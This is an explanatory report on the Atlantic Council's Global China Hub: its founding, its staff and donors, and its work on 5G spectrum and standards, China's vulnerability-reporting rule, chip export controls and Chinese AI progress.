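# The Atlantic Council's Global China Hub on Chinese AI and technology standards

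## The founding of the Hub, its people and its partners inside the Atlantic Council

The Global China Hub is the China programme of the Atlantic Council, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington that turned sixty-five in 2026 and promotes American leadership in the world alongside allies. The Hub follows what the Chinese government does abroad and recommends responses to policymakers. Much of its work is unrelated to technology, but a good part concerns artificial intelligence, semiconductors, mobile networks and the standards that allow networks to work together. The Hub is one of about sixteen programmes and centres at the Council. Several others also write about Chinese technology, so a Council report on Chinese AI may not come from the Hub.

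### Why the Council wanted a China programme

The Council founded the Hub in September 2021, according to *Global China Hub* (2022), the programme's entry in the Council's annual report of May 2022. Accounts that give 2022 are a few months late. Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and chief executive, wanted the Hub to be "unlike any other center at the Council". It would work with every programme that already dealt with China, rather than have its own region or subject, on the reasoning that no single programme could handle the large questions about China's rise alone. The Hub therefore spent its first months on joint events about Taiwan, human rights, development finance, the global information environment and China's ties with Russia.

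The Council gave the Hub three challenges to work on: China's growing influence on other countries, global institutions and democratic values; the effects abroad of political and economic change under Xi Jinping; and China's "drive to dominate emerging technologies" and its consequences for individual rights and privacy. The wording of the third assumes that this drive exists, which a researcher might have wanted to test. By November 2026, the Atlantic Council's page for the Hub described its work in more neutral terms, as tracking Beijing's actions and assessing China's rise "from multiple angles".

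For 2022, the Hub planned major work on the future of US-China technology competition. It also planned two research series, one on China's development of AI-enabled information operations (the use of AI to shape opinion abroad) and another on China's wider science and technology ecosystem.

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, so that a phone from one company can connect to a base station from another. Firms and governments negotiate standards in bodies such as 3GPP, which covers mobile networks, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications and radio spectrum. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad; here the term mainly means US limits on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Digital Silk Road is the part of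 China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure building abroad, that covers telecommunications, data centres and other digital infrastructure. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models complicate the case for export controls, because limits on chip sales do not stop a finished model from spreading once it is online.

### Directors and fellows

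David Shullman was senior director of the Hub by February 2022. He had spent nearly twelve years as a government expert on East Asia, starting at the Central Intelligence Agency and ending as deputy national intelligence officer for the region. He had then worked at the International Republican Institute on protecting democracies against Chinese and Russian influence.

Melanie Hart took up the post on 9 September 2024, and the Atlantic Council (2024) announced it the following week. Her background is closer to the Hub's technology work. At the State Department she developed the semiconductor strategy for the international fund under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Before that, she worked on 5G policy at the Center for American Progress. Hart still appears to be in charge. Her Atlantic Council staff profile, *Melanie Hart*, listed her as senior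 director in July 2026. On 21 September 2026 she wrote for the Council about the coming Trump-Xi summit and included AI safety among the issues she thought would decide it.

Both directors worked in the US government before joining the Hub. Their experience probably helps the Hub produce recommendations officials can use. It also makes the Hub less likely to spend much time on whether the United States should frame Chinese technology as a contest.

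Nonresident fellows, who contribute research without joining the staff, write much of the Hub's work on technology. Most have their main jobs elsewhere. The best documented example is Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking. In 2023 he was a consultant at Krebs Stamos Group, a security consultancy, and his Atlantic Council profile page later listed him at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Before that, he was an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Hanna Dohmen, Ngor Luong and Emily Weinstein also held research posts at the Georgetown centre while they were Hub fellows.

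The arrangement gives the Hub specialists whom a small programme would struggle to employ full time. It also makes it harder to tell which work belongs to the Hub. Luong's and Dohmen's Georgetown publications belong to Georgetown, even where the subject and argument are close to those of a Hub memo. Fellows with commercial jobs may also have commercial interests. SentinelOne, where Cary works, sells protection against the kind of hacking he writes about. Readers should know this, but it is no reason to discount his findings, most of which rest on public Chinese documents.

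Kenton Thibaut, who has written some of the Council's most detailed work on Chinese digital policy, belongs to the Digital Forensic Research Lab and not to the Hub, although her title is "senior resident China fellow." The Hub's web page doesn't reliably show which work is the Hub's either, because it collects whatever the Council's editors have filed under China. In November 2026, for example, its newest item was a column about a Ukrainian attack on the Crimean Bridge.

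### The other centres

The Council keeps most of its technology research in a division separate from the Hub, called the Atlantic Council Technology Programs. According to the Council's *Annual Report 2025/2026*, the division unites the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the GeoTech Center, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative and two smaller initiatives. The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, the Council's centre for strategy and defence, is also outside the division. It has been the Hub's regular partner on technology in the Global South, a loose term for developing and emerging economies, and in September 2026 the two jointly launched a strategy paper on that subject.

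The GeoTech Center works on technology policy in general, and China is only one part of that work. It published a study of China and technical standards in 2021. Its largest recent project was a commission on AI, which sat from October 2025 to June 2026 and ended with the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). The commissioners concluded that American leadership depends on public trust and that adopting AI matters as much as building frontier models. They asked for a national scorecard to measure progress, "calibrated export controls", and an "allied AI stack", meaning a set of compatible chips, models and services that the United States and its partners would offer other countries. Competition with China gets its own heading only in the last chapter. Neither Hart nor any of the Hub fellows named above wrote a chapter, so the commission's views on China are not evidence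 of the Hub's.

Fifteen of the nineteen commissioners came from companies, consultancies or law firms, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The report includes a statement that its findings should not be attributed to any one member. But Nvidia and AMD are two of the main sellers of AI chips, which gives the commission a stake in how anyone "calibrates" the controls on selling them.

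### Discourse power and the series that did not appear

The Hub began cooperating early with DFRLab, which uses open sources to investigate disinformation and influence campaigns. In February 2022 they jointly presented a book by Isaac Stone Fish on the Chinese Communist Party's influence among American elites. Shullman moderated the event, according to DFRLab's *Book Talk* (2022). The research on Chinese influence, however, was DFRLab's own and began before the Hub existed, with an October 2020 report on China's use of information manipulation.

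The Hub's promised series on AI-enabled information operations does not seem to have come out. The closest work is DFRLab's three-year project on "discourse power", a Chinese term. Thibaut's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2022) defines it as the ability to set the agenda for global governance, values and norms in a way that legitimises the use of state power. Chinese scholars divide it into the "power to speak", which is having a coherent vision of world order to put forward, and the "power to be heard", which is getting foreign audiences to see and accept that vision.

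Technical standards can convey values, just as speeches can. Thibaut traced how Chinese officials promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may fully control the internet within its borders, through the media, standards bodies and the sale of digital infrastructure. In her view, Chinese leaders care little why a government supports cyber sovereignty, because each supporter adds weight to a Chinese vision of the digital order. She did not argue that Beijing wants to make every country authoritarian.

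The second report, DFRLab's *Chinese discourse power* (2023), examined the strategy's results and found them uneven. China had spent over $1.5 billion a year on propaganda since 2008, but most studies suggested the messages did not resonate much with local audiences. Efforts to shape how people get their news, through content-sharing deals, infrastructure and advice on regulation, worked better. They worked best in countries that already restricted civic freedoms, where winning over a few members of the elite matters more than public opinion. This is a useful corrective to polling, though DFRLab called the pattern anecdotal.

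The 2023 report discusses AI mainly as a way to tailor messages. China had opened four state laboratories to study how big data could be used to tailor content to particular audiences, and a firm called Nebula was collecting and analysing foreign public opinion on China-related news for Chinese media. This is decent evidence of intent and some capability, but it doesn't show that AI made the propaganda more persuasive. The report also says that Chinese companies, academics and officials vote as a bloc in the ITU to get Chinese standards adopted. That claim calls for caution because only member governments have a formal vote there.

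DFRLab's researchers ended the project with recommendations to the US government. They concluded overall that Washington will fail if it treats Chinese influence as separate from economics, politics and technology. Their more recent investigations are narrower. In April 2026 they described how Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts linked to China, targeted the elections of the Tibetan parliament-in-exile.

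### Cary's work on software vulnerabilities

The Cyber Statecraft Initiative studies how cybersecurity and foreign policy intersect. The Council describes a major report, *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), as a joint work of the Initiative and the Hub. The report examines a Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers can exploit. Cary was a fellow at the Hub, and Kristin Del Rosso worked at the security company Sophos.

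The regulation took effect in September 2021. It requires companies doing business in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within forty-eight hours of discovering it, usually before anyone has written a fix. In the United States, such reporting is voluntary and goes to the companies concerned. The ministry must share its reports with China's national computer emergency centre, which runs a database open to partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a Chinese military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

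They also looked at a database that the Ministry of State Security itself runs. About 151 private companies supply it. Together, these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and hand over at least 1,955 vulnerabilities each year, at least 141 of them of "critical" severity.

This is strong evidence that organisations with hacking missions can see the reported flaws, but the evidence that they exploit them is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso reasoned that such organisations would be negligent not to, and pointed to Microsoft's observation that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, which are flaws with no fix yet. Microsoft thought the regulation was a likely cause. But the data covered less than a year, as Cary and Del Rosso admitted, and nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack. Some of what they learned also suggests that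 the system did not run smoothly. The older voluntary database published fewer vulnerabilities after the new rule came in, and the agencies seemed to be squabbling over jurisdiction.

They advised against copying China. The security company Mandiant had counted only nine days between the report of a flaw and its fix in 2018–2019, in data covering many foreign products as well as American ones. The US government has neither the mandate nor the capacity to defend private networks in that time, and a second compulsory database would mostly be a target for foreign spies. They recommended publishing confirmed vulnerabilities faster and gathering better intelligence on who in China is looking for flaws in which systems. Cary and Eugenio Benincasa, of the Center for Security Studies, later wrote about the people behind the system in a report on China's hacking contests.

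### From private workshop to memo to report

*Sleight of hand* draws on public documents, but much of the Hub's other technology work began with a closed meeting. The Hub invites officials, company staff and researchers to a private workshop, and a fellow then writes up the discussion as a strategic insights memo, a short paper that usually doesn't name the participants. In February 2024, for instance, a group met to discuss the outcome of the World Radiocommunication Conference, the ITU meeting that revises the international rules on radio spectrum. Luong's memo followed on 12 April. A second workshop in May, with technology developers, network operators and security experts, led to another Luong memo in August, addressed to the "security and technology community" of the United States and its allies. A full report on 5G followed.

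Dohmen's first memo of 2024 came from a workshop that the Hub ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit. The workshop was meant to test a framework for deciding which emerging technologies the government should promote or protect. The Scowcroft Center used the same format in 2023 for a memo on NATO. The Atlantic Council's list of memos mixes the work of several centres, and some entries give only "the Atlantic Council" as convener, so each memo needs checking before it is attributed to the Hub.

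Such a memo can show which arguments are circulating among people who do the work, and it sometimes reveals a practical obstacle that no public document mentions. Participants speak more freely when nobody will quote them, but readers can check little of what the memo reports. "Participants agreed" may cover twelve people or three, and an unnamed expert who recommends subsidies for network equipment may well work for a company that makes it. The organisers also choose the guests, and people who work on competing with China will seldom conclude that competition is the wrong goal. A memo is therefore decent evidence of expert opinion in Washington but poor evidence about China. The later reports are easier to judge because a named author has to give sources, though their research questions may come straight from the workshop.

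### Who pays

The Council publishes a list of its donors each year, in bands. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) puts these among the largest sources of cash:

| Amount in 2025 | Some of the donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | US Departments of Defense and State, Embassy of the United Arab Emirates, Coefficient Giving, Rockefeller Foundation |
| $500,000–$999,999 | Amazon Web Services, UK government, Norwegian foreign ministry |
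| $250,000–$499,999 | Google, Accenture, Carnegie Corporation of New York, Taiwan's representative office in Washington |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Nvidia, Palantir |

Several of these companies also had a seat on the GeoTech Center's AI commission. But the list covers the whole Council and does not show what each centre received.

Donor records show one grant for the Hub itself. In September 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, approved eighteen months of support for a US-China dialogue on high technology. Its grant description, *Atlantic Council of the United States, Inc*, states that American policymakers lack direct access to developments in China and often lack the technical background to understand them. The grant was meant to send a delegation led by Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, to meet Chinese technology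 firms and think tanks. The Hub took a Council delegation to Beijing in 2025 to look at Chinese technology, presumably under this grant.

Google's role is less clear. The Atlantic Council's page on its Global South project says the Council and Google had a "strategic partnership" in 2022 and 2023, which ended with the Council's 2023 strategy for the technology race with China. Google was already a donor before the partnership. It was in the $500,000–$999,999 band in 2020 and again in the Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024), and it was not among the donors of a million or more in 2022. If the lists are complete, Google gave less than a million dollars in cash in each year of the partnership. The amount matters less than Google's commercial interest in the strategy's subject, since Google sells cloud services and AI in the markets where the strategy wants the United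 States to beat China.

The Council answers such suspicions with its written *Intellectual Independence Policy*, which says that the organisation takes no positions of its own and that every publication represents its authors' views. Donors must accept that the Council keeps control of the content, and the acceptance letter for any gift of $250 or more must include that condition. A separate procedure covers money from foreign governments, which must agree to public disclosure. The Council generally refuses anonymous gifts but makes exceptions for individuals; in 2025 five anonymous donors gave at least $250,000 each.

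Critics have objected to the Council's funding from foreign governments. In September 2014 The New York Times reported on foreign governments' payments to Washington think tanks, including the Council. One concern in the article was that readers are told nothing false but do not get "the full story". Kempe responded that "our currency is our credibility". The Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* later put the Council's income from foreign governments at more than $20 million over six years, and objected that large donors become "strategic partners".

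Neither criticism concerned the Hub, and neither shows that a donor changed anything written about Chinese technology. But the independence policy answers only part of the complaint, because it forbids donors to dictate conclusions but cannot stop their money from influencing which subjects get a project. Taiwan's office in Washington gave between $250,000 and $499,999 in 2025, and in the same year the Hub did field research on how Taiwan can keep its remaining diplomatic partners. Nobody outside the Council can tell from the donor list alone whether the gift had anything to do with that research.

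## Technical standards and the contest over 5G, 2021–2024

The GeoTech Center, not the Hub, published the Council's study of China and technical standards in October 2021. In *Standardizing the Future*, Neaher, Bray and colleagues (2021) asked whether China was gaining unfair control over the organisations that write international standards, and found that the Chinese government wanted more influence but was far from dominating. The Hub's own work followed in 2024, when its nonresident fellow Ngor Luong, who was much more worried, wrote three papers on 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because 5G is one of the few fields in which China is ahead of the United States in the GeoTech Center's own figures.

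### Seats and votes

When a standards body adopts a company's patented technology, other manufacturers must pay to license it, and later products tend to build on the same design. Beijing wants a larger share of that business. Its China Standards 2035 plan, a fifteen-year programme released in 2020, aims, according to Neaher and colleagues, to raise the number of Chinese-owned international standards and put more Chinese experts into leading posts. Critics feared that China would pack the standards bodies with people who put the national interest above good engineering.

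To test this, the GeoTech team counted the full voting members from nine countries in thirty-nine standards bodies as of July 2021. They used the location of a company's headquarters as a stand-in for its nationality. Americans held at least half of the votes in eleven bodies, and none of the other eight countries held half in any. China had more members than the United States in only two bodies, but one of them was 3GPP, the body for mobile networks. The team also counted some leading posts below the top level:

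| Body and post | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Standards Association (electronics and computing), board members | 67% | 17% |
| Internet Engineering Task Force, working group chairs | 56% | 3% |
| Car Connectivity Consortium, voting members | 17% | 19% |
| 3GPP, voting members | 13% | 19% |
| ITU standardisation sector, rapporteurs (experts who lead work on a topic) | 4% | 28% |

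These numbers are good evidence that China did not already run standard-setting in general, but weaker evidence about its influence. Every government has one vote in the ITU, so China and the United States are each listed at 1 percent there, however much support they can gather from other countries. Where a company has its headquarters doesn't show how far a government can direct it. The team also had voting figures for only one date, so it left open whether China's share was growing.

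Neaher and colleagues interviewed people at the American National Standards Institute, the IEEE and the Open Geospatial Consortium, who agreed that China was far from dominating the membership. These interviewees know the process from the inside, but they have a reason to describe their own organisations as sound. Interviewees from law enforcement were more worried, and suspected that some apparently independent companies were acting for Beijing. Neaher and colleagues suggested that standards bodies might have to examine their participants more closely, but wondered whether bodies that depend on members' money would do it.

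Their main historical example was French colour television. France adopted its own system, SECAM, in 1967 and pressed its former colonies to use it. Most European countries chose the West German system, PAL, because it was easier to edit and worked better with other equipment, and some early SECAM users later switched. The team concluded that political pressure cannot make a worse standard win. One case is weak evidence for such a general rule, and France never had a home market the size of China's.

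They advised Washington to respond to China by investing in American technology, giving American standards organisations more money and supporting open-source standards, rather than by sending more delegates of its own. They also recommended keeping the same people attending meetings for years, since relationships matter there.

The report's outside partner was the American Edge Project, a technology industry coalition that Facebook helped to launch. According to the Atlantic Council's donor list for 2021, the coalition gave the Council between $100,000 and $249,999 that year, and Facebook gave at least $1 million. Facebook's head of strategic programs was interviewed for the report. The report's advice to put more public money into American technology suited the coalition better than its finding on China did. In the Atlantic Council's press release (2021), Frances Townsend, who chaired the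 coalition's national security board, stressed that China "aspires to be the world's dominant tech leader".

### The 6 GHz band

Luong's April memo, *Digesting the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference’s outcomes and implications* (2024), deals mainly with the World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC) of late 2023. Her August memo, *Stay ahead together* (2024), covers ways to compete with China on 5G. Her September report, *Forging the 5G future* (2024), compares China and the United States on the spectrum available for 5G and on who makes the network equipment.

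The mid-band, between 1 and 24 GHz, offers the best compromise for 5G. Lower frequencies travel far but carry little data, while higher ones carry a great deal but only over short distances, so they require more base stations. In the United States, the armed forces and other government users already hold much of the mid-band. In March 2023, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sells spectrum to mobile operators, also lost its authority to hold auctions.

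In April 2020 the FCC opened the entire 6 GHz band (5.925 to 7.125 GHz) to unlicensed devices, mainly for Wi-Fi. Anyone may use unlicensed spectrum within technical limits, whereas a licence gives one operator exclusive rights and therefore a reason to build an expensive network. In 2023 China instead allocated spectrum in the band to mobile networks, and Luong describes China as the first country to license 6 GHz for that purpose.

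China then sought support for its choice at the WRC in Dubai, which 163 countries attended. Its officials reportedly held more than fifty bilateral meetings there. That figure comes from a Chinese news article about the industry ministry, so it may exaggerate the ministry's efforts. Luong cites the same article in both her August memo and her September report, but the memo links the meetings to frequencies below 6 GHz and the report links them to the 6 GHz band itself.

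The campaign matters because of spectrum harmonisation, in which many countries assign the same frequencies to the same use. A manufacturer can then design one radio for all of them and spread the cost over many more sales. Luong argues that if most of the world gives 6 GHz to mobile networks, Huawei and ZTE will be able to make their equipment more cheaply, and equipment for countries that use other bands will cost more. American operators would have less mid-band spectrum than their foreign counterparts and a smaller market to buy from. The United States would risk "developing the technology in isolation".

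Governments at the conference identified parts of the band for mobile use. This permits mobile use but does not require any country to adopt it, so the matter remained unsettled. The American delegation kept the band unlicensed under the ITU's rules for its own region, and the State Department counted this as a success.

Luong adds that countries with over 60 percent of the world's population appear to support 6 GHz for mobile networks. Her figure includes Europe, which attached five conditions to its support. European governments proposed only the upper part of the band and wanted to remain free to use it for mobile networks, Wi-Fi or both. Brazil was considering a split, with Wi-Fi in the lower half and mobile networks in the upper. Canada and South Korea had sided with the United States. Much of the support Luong counts therefore falls well short of endorsing China's plan.

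The argument about costs is also incomplete. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung sell network equipment worldwide and can build 6 GHz radios for any government that wants them, so a shared band would lower their costs as well as Huawei's. No American company makes the antennas and base stations in question, and American operators and their customers are more likely to lose out.

An earlier dispute suggests that isolation may be less serious than it sounds. In 2015 the WRC refused to study the 28 GHz band, which the United States wanted for 5G, and much of the world settled on 26 GHz. Luong cites this as a warning in both the August memo and the report. But in the memo she also explains that 3GPP worked around the problem by defining a "tuning range", a span of frequencies that the same equipment can cover, so hardware for Europe's 26 GHz networks also works at 28 GHz in the United States. Her account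 of the dispute in the report omits this workaround, which would have weakened the warning.

Luong's main remedy, which relies on the same idea, is for the United States to open the frequencies from 7.125 to 8.4 GHz, known as the 7/8 GHz band, to mobile operators. Because the band is next to 6 GHz, one set of radios could perhaps cover both, which would let operators share in the savings without taking 6 GHz away from Wi-Fi. She acknowledges, however, that American military satellites use much of the band for secure communications.

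She gives less attention to the case for Wi-Fi. She grants that unlicensed spectrum encourages innovation and makes it easier for new companies to start, and that the FCC hoped for better rural broadband, but she does not weigh the commercial benefit to American suppliers. Broadcom, Qualcomm and Cisco are among the leading suppliers of Wi-Fi chips and equipment, and every country that opens 6 GHz to Wi-Fi becomes a larger market for them. A government that wanted American companies to profit could reasonably promote Wi-Fi abroad and accept more expensive mobile equipment at home.

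### Patents, engineers and proposals

Luong's evidence that China has too much influence over 5G standards consists mostly of counts. Luong cites a 2019 study by the data company IPlytics, which counted 1,529 standard-essential 5G patents owned by Chinese firms, 36 percent of the total, against 14 percent for American firms. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. But companies declare their own patents essential, generally without any outside check, and they have good reason to include patents that aren't. The Chinese government also subsidised patents. The figures were five years old when the report came out.

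Huawei had also sent 3,098 engineers to 5G standards meetings and filed 19,473 technical contributions. These numbers come from a 2020 paper by Melanie Hart and Jordan Link for the Center for American Progress, where Luong used to work. Hart became the Hub's senior director five days after Luong's report appeared. The Hub's two main commentators on 5G were therefore relying on the same research, though this does not make the numbers wrong. A contribution can be a major design or a small correction, and the total does not show how many 3GPP accepted.

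Luong herself supplies a good reason for doubt. She notes that Chinese participants often make dozens of low-quality proposals in the ITU's standardisation committees, with government subsidies for each one. Her source is a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*. As the title suggests, they were criticising the American debate. If the government pays by the proposal, a high count is partly a measure of the subsidy. The same doubt hangs over the more than 2,000 proposals that, by Luong's account, Huawei made to ITU study groups while Houlin Zhao of China led the organisation, from 2015 to 2022. (The United States then campaigned successfully for an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him.)

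In the August memo, Luong goes further and writes that China has "a history of manipulating" bodies like 3GPP. She documents heavy, subsidised participation but names no 5G specification that Chinese companies pushed through against better engineering. Chinese companies clearly have a lot of influence in 3GPP, and both her figures and the GeoTech Center's support that, but the charge of manipulation needs a different kind of evidence.

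She also softened a serious charge about Chinese backdoors, or hidden means of access. In August she wrote that they "are installed in products shipped abroad to offer intel to the Chinese government", but in the later report she wrote that they "could offer" it. Her example both times is Vodafone, which found such access in Huawei equipment. Vodafone described the best-known case as a diagnostic function that Huawei had failed to remove.

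Her choice of measures also makes the United States look weaker than a broader comparison would. At the report's launch, Daniel Gonzales of the RAND graduate school called the American position "very precarious", according to Communications Daily's *Experts Warn China May Be Winning the 5G and 6G Wars*. But he added that American companies probably still make the best modems and that the country is stronger in microelectronics. Luong said at the launch that it isn't easy to judge who leads in 5G.

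Luong mentions a Chinese target of 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards. China can reach it by persuading others to adopt Chinese designs or by adopting standards that others wrote, so its own policy does not point only towards a rival system.

Her recommendations follow the "promote, protect, coordinate" pattern that also shapes the Hub's work on chips and AI. She wants quicker studies of new mid-band spectrum, more research money, and the missing $3 billion for "rip and replace", the programme that pays American operators to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. For the standards bodies, she recommends tracking who holds the leading posts and the quality of contributions, which would be better measures than the counts she had to use. She and the GeoTech team hold similar views on copying China. Everyone at the May workshop opposed copying its subsidised financing,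 much as Neaher and colleagues had opposed copying its pursuit of seats.

None of Luong's three papers is about standards for AI itself. Hanna Dohmen's September 2024 Hub memo, in the same Atlantic Council series, *China's tech ambitions*, concerns China's AI development and future priorities. The GeoTech Center briefly discussed AI standards in 2021. Drawing on a 2018 Chinese white paper, Neaher and colleagues identified three motives for China: a bigger market for Chinese products that work with everyone else's, the money and standing that come from designing a standard, and a wish not to repeat what happened with the internet, whose rules the West had largely written.

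### The wireless industry's part

Much of Luong's evidence on spectrum comes from CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry. Its members include the big mobile operators, which want more mid-band spectrum under exclusive licence. The report draws on CTIA, or on consultants' studies on its website, for the estimate that government users occupy 61 percent of the frequencies from 3 to 8.4 GHz, the comparison of countries' 6 GHz policies, and the claim that federal agencies underuse parts of the 7/8 GHz band. It also cites a CTIA article, among other sources, for the warning about isolation.

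This material may well be accurate. Trade associations often have the best data, and some of Luong's other sources, such as the Government Accountability Office, support her view that Washington reallocates spectrum badly. But she does not tell readers that CTIA's members would gain directly from her first recommendation.

Neither the web edition of the report nor the Atlantic Council's page for the launch event names a sponsor, and the web edition has no acknowledgements. CTIA gave the Council between $250,000 and $499,999 in 2023, according to the Council's donor list. CTIA does not appear in the Council's *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023) or in its list for 2025. There is no public sign that the gift paid for the 5G work.

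Google, Meta and Apple all lobbied for unlicensed use of 6 GHz, and in 2023 Google and Meta each gave the Council more than CTIA did, so donations alone do not explain the Hub's view of spectrum. Industry also had more visible ways to be heard. According to the Atlantic Council's website, the panel at a Hub event in April 2024 included a vice president of the network equipment maker Ciena and the head of the Open RAN Policy Coalition. Luong's report recommends investing in Open RAN, a design that lets operators combine parts from different suppliers.

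### Towards Shanghai

Congress restored the FCC's auction authority in July 2025, in President Trump's budget law, and told regulators to find at least 800 megahertz of spectrum to auction. The law excludes the frequencies from 3.1 to 3.45 GHz and from 7.4 to 8.4 GHz. Luong had wanted faster studies of two bands for commercial 5G, and the exclusions cover all of one and all but 7.125 to 7.4 GHz of the other. The law doesn't exclude the 6 GHz band, so the FCC could in principle auction part of it. In January 2026, however, the FCC moved to allow more powerful unlicensed devices there, which strengthens Wi-Fi's position in the band.

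China will host the next WRC in Shanghai in 2027. In her August memo, Luong called the 7/8 GHz band "a strong candidate for US-led harmonization efforts" at that conference. American diplomats will find it harder to recommend the band to other countries while the law keeps most of it out of auctions at home.

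## Chips, export controls and Chinese AI, 2022–2026

The Hub was working on chips two years before Luong's papers on 5G appeared. From June 2022 it held private workshops with the Scowcroft Center, in partnership with Google, on how the United States and its allies should compete with China in technology. The workshops led to a joint strategy paper in June 2023 by Peter Engelke, a deputy director of the Scowcroft Center, and Emily Weinstein, a Hub fellow.

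In October 2022, while the workshops were under way, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to China. Much of what Engelke and Weinstein later wrote is about how far such controls should go.

### From the workshops to a strategy

A workshop the following winter examined how Beijing saw the contest. In *Assessing China’s approach to technological competition with the United States*, Engelke and Weinstein (2023) reported in April that China had responded to the October controls by retaliating against selected companies and people, looking for ways around the restrictions, bringing a case at the World Trade Organization and spending more on its own technology. It kept trading to hold on to foreign markets, and had not retaliated in kind or taken extreme steps such as shutting the biggest American companies out of its market. Engelke and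 Weinstein concluded that Washington could protect its most sensitive technology and keep trading in the rest.

China later came close to one of those extreme steps. In September 2025 the Chinese government barred its firms from buying Nvidia's products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), a commentary from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. The ban followed a loosening of American controls, and ITIF attributed it to Beijing's wish to support Chinese chipmakers. It is therefore poor evidence for Engelke and Weinstein's warning that aggressive controls might provoke tit-for-tat retaliation.

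In June, Engelke and Weinstein (2023) set out a strategy in *Global Strategy 2023* with three parts: promote, protect and coordinate. To promote innovation, they recommend that the government spend more on research and education and attract skilled immigrants. Federal research spending had fallen from about 2.2 percent of GDP in the early 1960s to 0.76 percent in 2023, while China's total research spending grew by 15 percent a year between 1995 and 2018. To protect know-how, the government can use export controls, sanctions, investment screening and counterintelligence. Coordination means persuading allies to adopt similar policies and offering nonaligned countries enough to win them over.

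The parts can work against one another. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised American-made electric vehicles, was a "promote" measure, but it angered the European Union and South Korea, whose help Washington needed on chips. Only the eighth of the ten recommendations deals directly with export controls.

Engelke and Weinstein assumed that China would not collapse as the Soviet Union had and that relations would stay strained or get worse. They thought the United States would want to keep its lead even if relations improved. They did not examine whether pursuing that lead helps keep relations bad.

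### Calibrated controls and their two risks

Engelke and Weinstein defined calibration as fine-tuning a policy to achieve its objective "without spillover consequence". Officials would first establish which foreign technologies China was trying to get and why each mattered to security. Chinese sources could help, such as the thirty-five articles a state newspaper published in 2018 on technologies for which China depended on imports, which researchers at Georgetown later compiled. Officials would then write narrow rules, because companies faced with vague ones tend to give up lawful sales too.

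Their most concrete proposal was a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The office would estimate each control's effects on supply chains, including those of allies, before it came into force. The Treasury had recently set up a similar unit for sanctions.

This definition is too demanding, because any control strict enough to hurt China will also cost somebody else money. Engelke and Weinstein did not say how much harm would be acceptable, or whether the October 2022 controls met the definition. They acknowledged the security reasons for those controls, then listed American companies that might lose ground because of them, including Nvidia and the equipment maker Applied Materials. In 2026 the GeoTech Center's commission also called for "calibrated" controls, a term people can agree on even when they disagree about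 where the limit should be.

They had been blunter in April, when they wrote that unilateral American controls are "eventually ineffective and counterproductive". Their evidence included a study in which Weinstein and Tim Hwang found that such controls usually hinder a rival without stopping it, and weaken as a technology becomes common. The claim is plausible, but "eventually" makes it hard to test. A government might also be content with a three-year delay in a field that moves as fast as AI.

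The strategy paper describes two main risks. The first is overreach, or "decoupling run amok", in which Washington damages its own companies and forces allies to choose sides. Washington took months to win over the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, and neither country published the details of its agreement. The second risk is that rivalry will end cooperation on norms for AI and biotechnology and on research into problems such as pandemics and climate change. Engelke and Weinstein therefore wanted Washington to keep dealing with China and to accept some risk in scientific collaboration.

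By September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the capacity to calibrate export controls. Licence approvals had almost stopped, tens of thousands of applications were waiting and specialist staff were leaving, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Coordination with allies had also changed. In *Reading between the lines*, the Atlantic Council's July 2025 dispatch on the American and Chinese AI action plans, Kenton Thibaut of DFRLab noted that the American plan would press allies to match US restrictions or face penalties. None of the six experts in the dispatch came from the Global China Hub.

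### What the 2024 workshop expected of Chinese AI

In July 2024 the Hub and the Special Competitive Studies Project held the second of two workshops on China's technology priorities. Dohmen (2024) summarised it that September in *Assessing China’s AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities*, a joint memo of the two organisations. Most of the judgements in the memo are those of unnamed participants.

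Dohmen reported differing opinions on how far Chinese models were behind American ones, ranging from six to twenty-four months. Kai-Fu Lee put the gap at six to nine months, but he was talking about his own company, 01.AI. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said "possibly two years".

The low estimates of the U.S. lead have proved more accurate. In April 2026 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. These comparisons exclude the leading companies' unreleased models. Dohmen's memo does not discuss open-weight models, which have since brought Chinese developers much of their success.

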